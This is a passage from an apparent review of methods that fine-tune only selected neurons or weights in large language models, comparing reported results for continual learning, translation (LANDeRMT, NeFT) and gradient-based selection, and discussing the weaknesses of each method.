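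Some of the "forgetting" is a change in how the models answer. After full fine-tuning on the biomedical data, accuracy on a college biology test fell by 50.7 points, but the probability of choosing option B rose from 23.9% to 71.5%, so the models may have retained their knowledge of biology.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with single weights instead of neurons. They sorted 1.4 million instructions into six kinds of thinking, such as remembering and analysing, and for each kind updated only the weights with the largest average gradients. This training raised a small Qwen3 model's average score on five benchmarks from 26.9% to 38.9%, compared with 26.0% when they updated random weights and 27.4% when they updated the lowest-gradient weights. Both controls forgot little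 on some benchmarks but also learned little. Nearly half of the gain from updating the highest-gradient weights came from a Chinese multiple-choice test, where the score rose from 0.02% to 28.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model may have learned little there beyond the answer format.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *LANDeRMT*, applied the Taylor score to translation between English and five other languages. They picked four layers of Bloom-7b1 and scored each neuron in them separately for every language. They classed the 90% of neurons whose scores varied least across languages as general, and assigned each of the rest to the language on which it scored highest. For each language pair, they trained the general neurons and those specific to that pair. This gave an average BLEU of 24.8 over ten translation directions, compared with 22.6 for full fine-tuning.

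In a test on four of those directions, training only the general neurons gave 26.1, slightly above the 25.5 from training every neuron in the four layers. The complete method, which also learns how to balance the two groups, reached 28.3. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a random division of neurons, so we can't tell how much the score contributed. Their variance rule also favours neurons with large scores. A neuron scoring 1.0 and 1.2 on two languages has a higher variance than one scoring 0.01 and 0.10, although the second neuron's score differs tenfold between languages. Xie and colleagues' relative threshold avoids this problem.

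The choice of neurons may not need to be precise. *Let's Focus on Neuron* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced NeFT, which fine-tunes a model once as a trial, finds the neurons whose weight vectors changed direction most, and then trains only those neurons, starting again from the original weights. On English-to-Chinese translation, training 9% of Llama-2-7b-chat's parameters this way gave a BLEU score of 28.7, compared with 22.2 for full fine-tuning. Adding neurons that had barely changed direction in the trial made translation worse, so the choice matters to some extent. But when Xu and colleagues selected neurons using a different sample of sentences, about a third of the list changed and BLEU stayed almost the same, at 28.6 instead of 28.5. They conclude that an approximate selection is good enough. If that also holds for Taylor scores, errors in the linear approximation matter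 less for choosing neurons to train than for explaining what each neuron does.
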